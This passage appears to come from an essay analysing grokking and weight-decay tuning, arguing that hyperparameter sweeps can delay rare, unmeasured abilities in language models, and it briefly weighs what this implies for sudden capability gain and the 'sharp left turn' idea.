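| 0 | Never | Never |

A developer who tuned λ on multiplication alone would have also made addition generalize about seven times sooner. But the two tasks are very similar, because they use the same inputs, count equally in the training loss and each have half of their table in the training set. A rare skill in a language model shares much less with the tasks that mostly determine the tuning score.

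Yongzhong Xu added a third task, x² + y² modulo 97, to addition and multiplication, and found that stronger weight decay helped all three closely related tasks, but not equally. With weight decay of λ = 0.1, addition took about 1 percent longer than multiplication to generalize, on average. With λ = 1.0, both generalized much faster, but addition took 38 percent longer than multiplication, and in one run it needed 30,500 steps while multiplication needed 17,900.

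A setting that helps one task can also harm another. *NeuralGrok* (2025) tests a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying slow trends in the gradients. In these experiments, raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 made a network learn addition modulo 97 sooner, but the higher value prevented a network from learning a harder formula with five inputs in the same number of steps. The two tasks used separate networks, but a developer has to choose settings for a large model that must learn both kinds of task.

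### How much data each ability gets

The reply is weakest when the training data covers some abilities less than others. According to Kataria's formula, halving the share of a table that is in the training set makes generalization take about four times as long, whatever the learning rate and weight decay. If the same rule held for separate abilities within one network, better settings would speed up generalization for all of them, but an ability with half the coverage would still take about four times as long as the others.

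*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports a large delay in transformers that answered questions combining two facts. They fitted their training targets by about step 100,000, but took until about step 1,000,000 to combine facts that had appeared in few training questions. The paper concludes that the network forms a general way of combining facts early and only gradually extends it to the other facts.

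Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* that delays were longest near the smallest dataset that allowed a network to generalize, as Power and colleagues had also found. On addition modulo 113, their network needed about 3,500 steps to generalize near that size and about 500 with plenty of data, although it fitted the training data within 500 steps in both cases. Plentiful data may explain why large language models seldom grok, but a large dataset can contain very little about a particular ability, and the data for that ability could still be near the minimum needed to generalize.

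Tuning can even lengthen the delay in an unmeasured ability. Suppose we add a third weight, w, to the version of the two-weight model in which the training data contain some information about v. Like v, w starts at 1 and should be 0, but the training data contain no information about w, so only weight decay shrinks it. One validation example in 10,000 depends on w, and the developer scores each configuration by its average error after 1,000 steps, with η = 0.1 as before.

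| λ | Average error after 1,000 steps | Steps until the error from w is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | about 230 |
| 0.01 | 0.00011 | about 2,300 |
| 0.001 | 0.00008 | about 23,000 |

The sweep selects λ = 0.001, with which the rare ability takes a hundred times as long to appear as with λ = 0.1. The score includes the rare ability but gives it too little weight to change the ranking. If the training data also contained examples of it in the same proportion, their effect on w would shorten the delay only to about 21,000 steps.

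This example counters the shared-speed reply because the measured ability no longer needs weight decay to generalize, so the sweep can select a weak penalty for a small gain in final error. If the training labels contained errors, the best λ would be larger and the delay shorter. In a real network, the two abilities would also share weights, so learning the common one could help the network learn the rare one. The example shows only that settings that give a good score can be bad for an ability the score barely includes.

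### Consequences for sudden capability gain

Loss can therefore fall smoothly while individual abilities develop unevenly or late. In Muckatira and colleagues' runs, the training loss fell steadily, but the grammatical patterns improved at different points. Accuracy on the first determiner set rose from 28 percent at step 300 to 70 percent at step 500. Accuracy on "There is" sentences was still only 60 percent at step 600, so an evaluation then would have missed the later improvement.

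How sudden such a change looks depends partly on the measure. Over the same 200 training steps, the model's average preference for the correct determiner phrase, measured as a difference in log-probability, moved from −1.61 to −0.82 and then to +0.23. This preference changed at a fairly even pace, but accuracy rose quickly because many pairs crossed from slightly wrong to slightly right. Improvement looks even more sudden on tasks with many steps. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, raising the success rate on each step from 80 to 95 percent raises the chance of finishing from about 1 percent to 36 percent. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude from grokking that researchers who see surprising jumps should look for measures that track the steadier improvement underneath.

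Zhu and colleagues also found smoother transitions in language tasks than in modular arithmetic, even though they enlarged the initial weights to induce a delay. The jump that Sun and colleagues observed was abrupt, but they were rewarding that ability directly and could see it improve. None of these experiments found an ability in a large model that was late, abrupt and unmeasured.

A small effect on the loss is also weak evidence about whether an ability is dangerous. The late abilities in these experiments include subject–verb agreement and modular addition. A dangerous ability might also affect few tokens in ordinary text, but it would probably depend on many common skills that do affect the loss, such as writing code or following a long argument. Progress in those skills would give a developer some warning, although the developer could still misjudge when the model could combine them.

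The staggered timing also fits poorly with the sharp left turn that Soares describes, in which a system becomes capable in many domains at about the same time. Li, Fan and Zhou found that different subjects improved at different points in training, and Muckatira and colleagues found the same for patterns of grammar. Many small delays like these would produce a series of separate surprises. A broad jump would require a late ability that many others depend on, and none of these studies identified one.
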